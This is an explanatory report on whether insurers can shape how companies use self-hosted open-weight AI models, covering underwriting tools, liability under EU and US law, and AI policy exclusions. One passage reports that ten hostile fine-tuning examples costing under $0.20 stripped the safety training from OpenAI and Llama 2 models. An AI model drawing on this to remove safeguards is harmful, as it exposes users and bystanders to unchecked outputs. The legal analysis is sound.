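# Can private insurers regulate the use of open-weight AI models?

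## How can an insurer act as a regulator of AI use?

An insurer agrees to pay for specified losses in return for a fee, the premium, and usually sets terms that affect how the customer behaves. A fire insurer may want sprinklers in a warehouse, and a car insurer may charge a haulage firm more after every crash. Because many firms cannot borrow money or win customers without insurance, these terms can steer conduct much as a public rule does. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance, and in the 2020s they began to ask whether it could work for artificial intelligence. Far fewer have asked about open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own computers, so most answers about them are inferred from AI insurance in general or from other industries.

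### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. A model often has billions of weights, which are adjusted during training until it performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets others download, run and modify the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the provider's service.

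The provider of a closed model can influence how a business uses it by keeping records of requests, blocking some of them, or cutting off the customer. A company that self-hosts an open-weight model, meaning that it runs the model on computers it owns or rents, has no such provider. It can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, or replace it with another overnight, and keep no records of any of this. The company is both the deployer (the party that puts the model to use) and the only party that can see what the model does. The developer that trained the model may not know that the company exists, but the company's insurer does, because it has a contract with the company whatever model the company runs.

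### The parts of an insurance policy

In underwriting, an insurer decides whom to cover, on what terms and at what price. The underwriter asks about the applicant's business, precautions and past losses, then offers a policy with a limit (the most the insurer will pay) and often a deductible (the first part of any loss, which the policyholder bears). An exclusion removes a type of loss from cover. For example, most general liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. A condition of cover is something the policyholder must do or keep true, or the insurer may refuse to pay.

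Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so that one disaster does not ruin them. A reinsurer takes on part of an insurer's risk in return for part of the premiums. Reinsurers therefore influence what ordinary policies cover, because an insurer that cannot reinsure a type of loss will hesitate to cover it.

Liability policies, which pay what the policyholder owes to other people, matter most for regulation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to people who win compensation for wrongful harm.

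Moral hazard and judgment-proof firms also come up throughout the debate. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. If such a firm has $1 million and owes its victims $20 million, it loses only $1 million and its victims don't receive the other $19 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it one-twentieth of the incentive that the law intends. Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

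### The claim that insurers regulate

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurance can make firms more careful, though economists long saw it as a cause of carelessness because of moral hazard. A firm learns little about what to do from a vague threat of being sued. An insurer that has to price the threat turns it into specific measures, each with a sum of money attached.

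The argument that insurers can regulate rests on their motive and their information. Once an insurer has collected a premium, it keeps more of the money if it prevents accidents. Competition also gives it a reason to prevent them, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Insurers also collect applications and claims from thousands of firms, while government inspectors see a small sample of what firms do and judges see only what the parties bring to court. As a result, an insurer often knows better than the policyholder what a precaution is worth, although the policyholder knows which precautions it has taken.

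A public agency generally has to decide whether to require a safety measure of everyone. An insurer can instead let each firm choose and charge higher premiums to those that don't adopt the measure, so the firms that can adopt it cheaply will do so. The Cato Institute's condensed version of the article compares this to a tax on risky behavior.

Insurers have about seven tools for the job:

- Refusal. An insurer can turn an applicant away, or turn away a whole activity by means of an exclusion. Refusal bites hardest where people need cover in order to act at all. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, gives the example of home buyers, most of whom need a mortgage, which they cannot get without homeowners insurance.

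- Conditions. The insurer offers cover only if the firm adopts a given practice, such as a second proof of identity when staff log in.

- Pricing. The insurer charges less to those who take precautions. Car insurers have often given 20% off to owners who fit Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car.

- Monitoring. The insurer watches conduct during the policy. Underwriters of pollution cover send engineers to look at how a landfill is built, and some car insurers track driving electronically. Trout reports an American study in which safer drivers were the ones who tended to accept such tracking, and then became 30% safer still.

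- Claims denial. Checking every application in full would be expensive, so insurers commonly accept the answers and investigate only the few policyholders who later make a claim. If the insurer finds a material falsehood that it relied on, it can cancel the policy and pay nothing.

- Safety research and advice. Product liability insurers review designs and warning labels, and car insurers jointly pay for crash tests.

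- Lobbying. Car insurers pressed the US government to make airbags compulsory, which spared them from persuading drivers one at a time.

The first tool requires very little knowledge of the policyholder, whereas conditions, pricing, monitoring and denial all require the insurer to find out what the firm does. Insurers have mostly used the first tool on AI so far. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as "regulating by withdrawal".

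### The sceptical reply

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American professors of insurance law, answered in 2022 that the case for insurers as regulators uses the wrong comparison. Suppose that insurance makes a firm 10% more careless and the insurer's inspections then win back 8%. The insurer has done real work, and the world is still 2% worse off than it would have been without the policy. On their view most of what Ben-Shahar and Logue describe is of this kind, an effort to limit damage that insurance itself creates. They say of deductibles in particular that these are simply the absence of insurance. (Trout thinks that this goes too far, since people do not respond to cover in a straight line and a small deductible can change behavior a good deal.)

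They also doubt that insurers have much motive to make their clients safer. An insurer that pays for safety improvements may lose the client the next year to a rival, which can offer the now safer client a lower premium without having paid for the improvements. A client may also become safe enough to drop its cover altogether.

Insurers can also reduce liability without reducing harm. A liability insurer pays when its client loses or settles a lawsuit, so it can reduce its payments either by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove. Insurers will probably favor legal manoeuvres where these are cheaper than prevention, and clients may prefer this too. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) retells a story from insurance against shareholder lawsuits, in which two senior insurance officials wrote a customer detailed recommendations for avoiding losses. The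 customer sent them back and did not want them in the company's files, presumably because a list of known weaknesses would help anyone who later sued.

Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and even the sceptics accept that specialist insurers can be good at it. The two sides disagree about how often insurers reduce harm and whether anyone can predict when they will.

### Trout's two-step test

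Cristian Trout tries to answer the second of those questions. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, so he has a professional interest in the answer. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote for a general audience with two of the company's co-founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, argues that insurance could reduce the risks of AI as Benjamin Franklin's insurance reduced the risk of fire in Philadelphia. His academic article is more cautious, and its test is useful to sceptics too.

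Like the sceptics, he judges insurers by their net regulatory effect, which is the harm their efforts prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds. The baseline is the same activity without insurance, under the same liability law.

The first step is to ask what is distorting the firm's incentives before any insurer arrives. In a world where firms are rational and well informed, can pay for all the harm they do, and face courts that work properly, they already take every precaution that is worth its cost. Insurance cannot improve on that and can only add moral hazard. So insurers have room to do good only where something has already gone wrong. Judgment-proofness is the textbook case. Trout adds several others:

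- competition, when safety research costs a lot up front and rivals can copy the results;
- customers who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one;
- financial distress, which makes next month's revenue more pressing than a rare accident;
- the expectation of a government bailout;
- overconfidence, especially about disasters that have not happened yet.

He concludes that insurers have more room to regulate where the harm is rare, large and falls on outsiders. If a product regularly hurts the people who buy it, the firm loses business whether or not it has an insurer. Insurers cannot regulate a firm's own deliberate attacks or misuse, because a firm cannot insure itself against them.

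The second step is to ask whether insurers can use the room they have. Trout considers the policyholder, the risk, the type of insurer and the market. Insurers put far more effort into large commercial clients than into consumers and small businesses, because each inspection costs about the same but protects much less money when the client is small. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Insurers struggle with harms that surface decades later, as asbestos disease did, with criminals who adapt, and with technology that changes faster than claims data accumulate. Specialist insurers and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have performed best. Insurers can insist on answers in a hard market, when cover is scarce, but few want to annoy a client with questions in a soft market, when cover is cheap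 and they compete hard for customers.

Trout applies the test to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models. He finds a lot of room at the first step but little chance that insurers will fill it unless the law makes those companies buy cover. He does not apply the test to businesses that self-host open-weight models, so what follows is an inference. A small company running a downloaded model plausibly scores high on the first step because it has few assets, little experience with the technology, and customers who cannot tell which model it uses. The race between developers and the copying of safety research, which are prominent in Trout's analysis, matter much less for such a company. But it scores badly on the second step because it is a small account with a novel risk, and insurers inspect small accounts least.

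### A worked example

A hypothetical calculation shows how the two steps fit together. A firm with $600,000 in assets runs an AI system that could cause $5 million of harm to other people, and the firm would be legally liable for all of it. The chance of this happening in any year is 2%, and a safety control that costs $30,000 a year would cut it to 1%.

For $30,000, the control lowers the annual chance of a $5 million loss by one percentage point, which is worth $50,000 a year to society. The uninsured firm has only $600,000 to lose, so the same reduction is worth $6,000 a year to it, and it does not buy the control.

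If the firm has full cover, the fair premium, excluding the insurer's expenses and profit, is $100,000 without the control (2% of $5 million) and $50,000 with it. If the insurer charges these premiums, the control saves the firm $50,000, so the firm buys it. If the insurer charges $100,000 either way, the control saves the firm nothing, so the firm doesn't buy it. The table also shows a second firm that faces the same risk but has $50 million in assets.

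| Firm and cover | Expected yearly cost without the control | Expected yearly cost with the control | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 in assets, uninsured | $12,000 | $36,000 | No |
| $600,000 in assets, premium reflects the control | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| $600,000 in assets, flat premium | $100,000 | $130,000 | No |
| $50 million in assets, uninsured | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
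| $50 million in assets, flat premium | $100,000 | $130,000 | No |

The larger firm illustrates the sceptics' argument. Without insurance, it would have bought the control because its own money was at stake. A flat-premium policy removes that incentive, so the firm doesn't buy the control, and insurance has made the world more dangerous. The flat premium changes nothing for the smaller firm, which would not have bought the control anyway. Insurance improves on the uninsured outcome only in the second row.

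The small firm also has no financial reason to choose the second row, because it expects to lose $12,000 a year if it is uninsured and careless but pays $80,000 if it is insured and careful. A firm that looks only at expected cost will not buy the policy unless a law, a lender or a customer requires it, which is why Trout says judgment-proof firms have to be made to buy insurance.

The economics that Trout surveys adds two refinements to this example. First, money a firm has spent on precautions is no longer there for victims to collect if an accident bankrupts it, so precautions effectively cost a firm with few assets slightly less. At these odds, this raises the control's value to the firm only from $6,000 to $6,300. Second, and more important, the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its assets. If the two together are worth $3 million or more, the firm will buy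 the control without any insurer, because cutting the risk of losing $3 million by one percentage point is worth $30,000. A startup with few assets but good prospects may therefore be more careful than its balance sheet suggests, while one struggling to survive until next quarter may be less careful.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers base most premiums for cyberattack cover on a company's revenue or industry, because they have no good way of measuring how well it protects itself. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for AI insurance, where the systems are harder to assess.

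The insurer could instead cheaply take a firm's word that it has the control, then refuse to pay if the control turns out to be missing. This works on the larger firm, which would save $30,000 a year by skipping the control but risk a 2% chance of a $5 million bill, an expected cost of $100,000 a year. It fails on the small firm, which would lose its $600,000 if the insurer refused to pay, just as it would without cover. A 2% chance of that loss costs $12,000 a year on average, which is still less than the control. As long as losing its cover is the only penalty, the small firm does better to claim falsely that it has the control.

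So the insurer has to check for the control before an accident, and its checks have to be fairly reliable. Suppose that the small firm can claim the $50,000 discount without having the control, and that if it is caught it only has to pay the full premium. Installing the control is then better for the firm than lying only if the insurer catches more than 60% of false claims, since 60% of $50,000 is the $30,000 that the control costs. A questionnaire that catches one false answer in three is not enough. The control creates $20,000 of net benefit a year, so an audit that costs more than that uses up the whole gain.

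The example therefore depends on whether the insurer can see the control. This is difficult for AI of every kind because, according to CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether the precautions they describe exist. It is harder still when a client self-hosts an open-weight model, because the client can offer only the records it has chosen to keep, whereas the provider of a closed model also keeps its own.

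## Who is liable when an open-weight model causes harm?

Companies buy liability insurance mainly because the law can make them pay for harm to others. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) notes that liability rules drive demand for insurance in many industries. So whether insurers can influence the users of open-weight models depends first on who must pay when one causes harm.

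Suppose an online shop sells heating equipment, and the assistant on its website runs on an open-weight model. One customer asks whether he can leave a paraffin heater on overnight in a closed bedroom. The assistant answers yes, and he ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. Another customer asks whether she can cancel a €3,000 order for free. The assistant wrongly answers yes, and she loses the money.

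Five parties contributed to those answers. A developer trained the model and released the weights, and a hosting platform such as Hugging Face offers them for download. A fine-tuner retrained the model on customer-service conversations and published the new version. A product maker built that version into a software package that it sells under its own brand. The shop, as the deployer, runs the package on its own servers. One company may fill several of these roles, and a shop with a good programmer can do without a product maker.

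### The claim against each party

The poisoned customer has no contract with the developer, so he would have to show either that it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that its product was defective, which makes a commercial seller liable even if it was careful. Weil and colleagues expect that when an AI system is simply not good enough for its task, liability will generally fall on its developers and providers. For a closed model, the developer and provider are usually the same company, which still controls the model when the harm occurs. The developer of an open-weight model no longer controls it, so the customer would have to prove that the fault was already in the original weights. The developer would reply that it never offered those weights as a source of advice on heaters.

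The claim against the hosting platform is even weaker. The platform stores files that other people made, and the customer would probably have to show that the platform knew something was wrong with this particular file.

The fine-tuner changed how the model behaves, so a customer could argue that the fine-tuner should have tested the result. Fine-tuning can cheaply damage a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing under $0.20, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. The same method worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. But the fine-tuner may be a hobbyist known only by a username, who is hard to find and has little money.

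The product maker is easier to sue, because it chose the model, put its name on the package and took payment. The shop can sue it for breach of contract, and the poisoned customer can sue it over a defective product.

Most customers would make a claim against the shop first, because they know its name, they have a contract with it, and the answer appeared on its website. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$800. The decision isn't binding on other courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on which model the airline used or where it ran.

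### Licences and indemnities

After paying the customer, the shop or the product maker may want the developer to share the cost. The licence that came with the weights largely determines how much the shop or maker can recover. A licence normally contains a warranty disclaimer, which withdraws any promise about quality, and a limit on the developer's liability to the user. Some contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to pay for certain claims that outsiders bring against the other.

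| Terms | Promise about quality | Liability to the user | Indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (used for DeepSeek's R1) | None | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 (used for many of Alibaba's Qwen models) | None, unless the law requires one | None, unless the law requires it, as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts | Anyone who passes the model on with a warranty of their own must indemnify the original contributors for it |
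| Meta's Llama licences | None | None | The user indemnifies Meta against outsiders' claims that arise from the user's use of the model |
| Typical business terms for a closed model | Few | Capped, often at one year's fees | The provider defends the customer against copyright claims |

The main protection that closed providers offer and open-weight licences lack is a copyright indemnity. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all introduced one around 2023, usually on condition that the customer keeps the provider's filters on and does not set out to infringe. But IBM makes a similar promise for its open-weight Granite models when customers run them on IBM's own platform.

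None of these indemnities would help the heating shop, because its customers' complaints are not about copyright. If it had paid a closed provider €6,000 in the past year, a cap at one year's fees would limit its claim to €6,000, however badly the customer was hurt. Providers of finished AI products also pass losses on to their customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. A company that moves from a closed model to an open-weight one therefore gives up much less contractual protection against claims over damaging advice than it might expect.

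These terms bind only the people who accept them. The poisoned customer never agreed to the Apache licence, so its disclaimer does not stop him from suing the developer.

### Subrogation

Subrogation is an insurer's right to take over its policyholder's claim against whoever was at fault, once the insurer has paid for the loss. A car insurer that pays for its customer's repairs can sue the driver who caused the crash. Subrogation lowers the insurer's costs, and it means the party at fault can still be made to pay when the victim is insured.

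The insurer gets only the rights that its policyholder had. Suppose the shop downloaded the model itself and owes the poisoned customer €200,000, which its insurer pays. The insurer now holds whatever claim the shop had against the developer. If the shop accepted a licence under which the developer owes it nothing, that claim is probably worthless. Under a Llama licence, the shop may even owe Meta money if the customer sues Meta as well.

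The insurer could instead argue that the developer was partly to blame for the injury and should contribute its share. Whether a licence also blocks that claim depends on its wording and on national or state law. The insurer would still have to prove a fault in the original weights. This is easier in one respect than with a closed model, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the question, provided that the shop kept its settings and the text of the conversation. The developer may also be abroad, or be a small research group that can't pay.

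The victim's insurer is in a better position because the victim never accepted the licence. If a private health insurer pays the customer's hospital bill, it takes over his rights rather than the shop's.

If the shop's insurer cannot recover the loss from the developer, it has more reason to care how the shop tests and supervises its assistant, but it puts almost no pressure on the developer. The same is largely true of closed models, because of the liability caps.

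### The European Union

The EU is replacing its 1985 product liability rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defect, even if the manufacturer took every care. This applies whether the software runs in the cloud or on the user's own machines. Germany's draft act has the same rule, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

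The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that the victim does not use purely for work, and the loss of private data. Only people can claim, not companies. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the customer with the cancelled order has to rely on her contract or on other national law. Many of the mistakes a customer-service assistant can make cause only financial loss.

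Even the poisoned customer's claim could fail. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new Directive likewise states that information is not a product. But it also states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. The shop would cite the rule on information and the customer would cite the rule on unexpected behavior, and it is unclear which would win.

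The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. To be exempt, an open-weight model must therefore meet two conditions. First, its developer must let users freely use, modify and redistribute it, and must openly share the source code. Many well-known models may not meet this condition, because some developers publish weights without the training code and Meta's licences restrict certain uses. Second, the release must be non-commercial. A free release can still be commercial, because the Directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds his own software, thinks that a free tool on a company's website would not qualify for the exemption, but says he isn't sure (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A company that gives away weights to attract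 customers to its paid services is in a similar position. A university that publishes a model for research is far more likely to be exempt.

When the exemption does apply, a manufacturer that builds the exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, and the developer is not. If the developer isn't exempt, the customer can claim the full amount from either of them, and whichever one pays can seek a share from the other under national law. A small software maker, with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, can have the product maker agree in advance to give up this right. The European Parliament and Council wrote no such rule for larger developers, so it is unclear whether a standard licence disclaimer would protect them.

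**Substantial modification.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it to use commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a hazard. The modifier is not liable if it proves that the harm came from a part it did not modify. This is hard to prove for a neural network because retraining can alter behavior that the fine-tuner did not mean to change.

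Gomes points to a gap in the EU's separate AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines make a fine-tuner responsible as the provider of a model only if the modification is significant, and retraining that removes safeguards uses too little computing power to count. The Directive's test depends on risk, so the same fine-tuner could fall below the AI Act's threshold and still be a manufacturer for liability purposes. Oddly, though, removing the safeguards may be less likely to count as a substantial change under the Directive if the developer foresaw in its risk assessment that users would do so.

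**Companies that build their own assistant.** Gomes lists product liability as a constraint on deployers of modified models. That is broader than the Directive's text, because a shop that buys a finished package and uses it is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky likewise notes that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT remains liable for mistakes in them, but under the ordinary rules. The heating shop could count as a manufacturer if it assembled its assistant from downloaded weights. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and the first commercial use of a product that was never on the market counts as putting it into service. On that reading, the shop would face no-fault liability if it built the assistant itself, but not if it bought one.

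If a defendant fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely. A self-hosting company that kept no logs has nothing to disclose, but a court may then be more willing to find that proof is excessively difficult. Logs are therefore useful to the company's insurer as well as to the victim.

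The rules apply to products first sold or used commercially after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A 2025 model that somebody fine-tunes in 2027 could therefore be subject to the Directive, with the fine-tuner treated as its manufacturer.

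Member states have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five, including Spain, with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Since a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, a victim in a country that misses the deadline has to sue under existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

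National law also still governs claims based on fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

### The United States

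In the United States, liability comes mostly from state law, much of it made by judges. Besides negligence and product liability, Weil and colleagues discuss the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. They think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. A shop would then be liable for its AI assistant much as it is for a sales clerk, even if it had chosen and supervised the assistant carefully.

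Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are more doubtful that existing law is adequate. Nobody can sue an AI system, because it is not a legal person, and an influential summary of American product liability law defines products mainly as tangible goods. They also argue that the more a system decides for itself, the harder it is to trace an injury to a choice by the developer, fine-tuner, deployer or user.

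California dealt with part of this problem in a 2025 statute, AB 316, which has been in force since January 2026. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. That covers almost everyone in the open-weight chain. However, the statute does not divide liability among defendants, and each can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Texas also passed an AI law in 2025 that applies to both developers and deployers, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so it gives an injured customer no new claim.

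The most relevant case is a Florida mother's lawsuit over the suicide of her son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design and allowing a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The ruling may do little to expose open-weight developers to liability. The supplier of a component that is not itself defective is generally liable only if it took a substantial part in building the component into the final product, and a developer that publishes weights for strangers to download does not do this.

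### Who has reason to buy cover

In Europe the product maker has the strongest reason to buy insurance. It is liable even when it is not at fault, and it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes victims. National law cannot cap the amount, and claims can arrive for ten years after the product first goes on sale, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If the developer is exempt, the product maker has nobody upstream to share the cost. Insurers and lawyers have started to warn companies about these risks. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional cover against the new rules, and a trade press release, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns German insurance brokers of possible gaps in their clients' existing policies.

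Deployers in both the US and Europe have reason to buy liability insurance, because customers sue them first and the model's licence usually leaves them to cover the damages. Deployers with few assets to lose have less reason to buy it. A company that sells fine-tuned models resembles a product manufacturer, whereas an anonymous hobbyist who gives them away is unlikely to consider insurance.

Developers have the least reason to buy insurance for this kind of harm. Their licences protect them from claims by companies that use their models. Victims can still sue them directly, but such claims are uncertain in Europe and even harder in the United States. Courts could change this by deciding that a free release is commercial, or that published weights can be a defective component. Until they do, an insurer that wants an open-weight model used more safely has to work through product makers and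 deployers, because the developer may never need a policy.

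## What do current policies exclude, and does that change which models companies use?

Until recently, ordinary American business policies did not mention AI. If a company's chatbot caused an injury, the company could claim on its general liability policy because the policy did not exclude the loss. Insurers call this silent cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that general policies covered hacking losses they had not priced. They excluded hacking from those policies and sold separate cyber insurance. Insurers are now doing the same with AI, but faster. Some exclude AI losses, and a smaller group sells affirmative cover, which names AI losses as insured.

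An exclusion can influence whether companies choose open-weight or closed models only if it applies differently to the two, either in its wording or in practice.

### Verisk's standard forms

About 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could add to policies from 1 January 2026.

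The forms mainly change commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that American businesses buy against claims by outsiders. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and its Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and copying someone else's work in an advertisement. For harm that arises out of generative AI, form CG 40 47 removes both coverages and CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy section for products and completed operations, which pays for harm caused by a company's goods after sale or by its work after the job is finished.

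Verisk's definition of generative AI, drawn partly from government sources, covers "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. An open-weight chatbot on a company's own server fits this definition as well as a closed one does. A downloaded model that only sorts factory parts into good and defective probably doesn't, although an insurer could argue that its output is a "response". Lyons uses such a system to illustrate the danger of AI, a badly adjusted camera that passes thousands of faulty parts, but the exclusion he describes may not apply to it.

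The forms are broad because American courts often read "arising out of" to require only some causal link. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer can invoke the exclusion. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, adds that the exclusion may apply even when a supplier or consultant used the AI, or when the company's own staff checked and approved the result.

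Suppose the heating-equipment shop were American and its policy included CG 40 47. The insurer could refuse to pay the customer who was poisoned after the shop's AI assistant gave him bad advice about a paraffin heater. Under CG 40 48 it would still have to pay him, because his claim is for bodily injury. The other customer, who lost €3,000 on an order that the assistant told her she could cancel, suffered no injury or property damage, so general liability insurance would not normally cover her claim even without an exclusion.

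### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion and other filings

In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, form PC 51380, for three other kinds of policy: directors and officers cover (lawsuits against a company's leaders over their decisions), errors and omissions cover (professional mistakes), and fiduciary cover (for people who manage benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, prints it in full. The form excludes claims arising from any "actual or alleged" use of AI "by any person or entity", so it can apply even if the policyholder didn't use AI. Berkley's examples include products that incorporate AI, failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated, and promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent, which closely resemble the cancelled order.

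Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than Verisk's. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes the model that sorts factory parts and perhaps a spam filter. Hunton's lawyers doubt that brokers, claims handlers and judges can apply such a definition consistently, since few of them know how AI systems work.

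Another of Berkley's examples is a company's inadequate AI policies or training. The exclusion therefore applies to a company that neglected to supervise its chatbot as much as to one that tested the chatbot, logged its answers and had staff review them. An insurer that uses this wording gives up the chance to reward the second company for its precautions.

The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence lists AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity among the other insurers that have written their own exclusions. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but CSIS reports that the company has no current plans to use its exclusion. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a version that is narrower than Berkley's because it applies to the use of generative AI "by the insured". A company whose outside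 architect used a chatbot could argue that it had not used AI itself, but a company that runs its own open-weight model could not make that argument.

| Exclusion | Cover it alters | Trigger | Effect on a company self-hosting an open-weight chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | Inside |
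| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | Inside, for claims such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Injury or property damage arising out of generative AI | Inside, if its products or finished work cause the harm |
| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Actual or alleged use of AI by anyone | Inside, as are companies using much simpler models |
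| Version quoted by Dubose and Van Houten | Varies by insurer | Use of generative AI by the policyholder | Inside |

*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes cyber insurance as still the steadiest source of cover for AI losses. Many cyber insurers treat an attack on an AI system like any other attack. If a criminal tricks a self-hosted assistant into handing over customer records, the company may well have cover, but cyber policies offer little cover for losses from an AI's bad advice. Fenwick also warns that insurers can narrow cover without a visible AI exclusion, by changing a definition or a question on the application form. Some insurers cover AI losses but cap them at a small part of the policy's limit.

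### Wording about open-weight models

No exclusion that insurers, regulators or law firms have made public refers specifically to open-source, open-weight, self-hosted or foreign-developed models. Some exclusions do name products. For example, ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* mentions wording that names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney or DALL-E, all of which are closed. Insurers generally use such names as examples, so the exclusion would probably still apply to a company that replaced ChatGPT with a Llama model on its own server.

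Private wording may differ from the public forms, because insurers negotiate terms privately with large clients and sell some policies whose forms they don't have to file with a regulator. But law firms that represent policyholders have searched the public forms for unexpected limits on coverage, and a clause aimed at open-weight models would be an obvious one to report.

The US government has come closer to such a clause. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, first proposed banning contractors from using AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. It then replaced the ban with a preference for American language models, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Either version would affect companies that run Chinese models such as DeepSeek or Qwen.

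An exclusion that treats all models alike can still leave users of open-weight models more exposed. If an insurer adds CG 40 48, a company loses cover for copyright claims over its advertisements. A customer of a closed provider may still have the provider's copyright indemnity if it met the conditions, but a company that downloaded its model usually has no indemnity.

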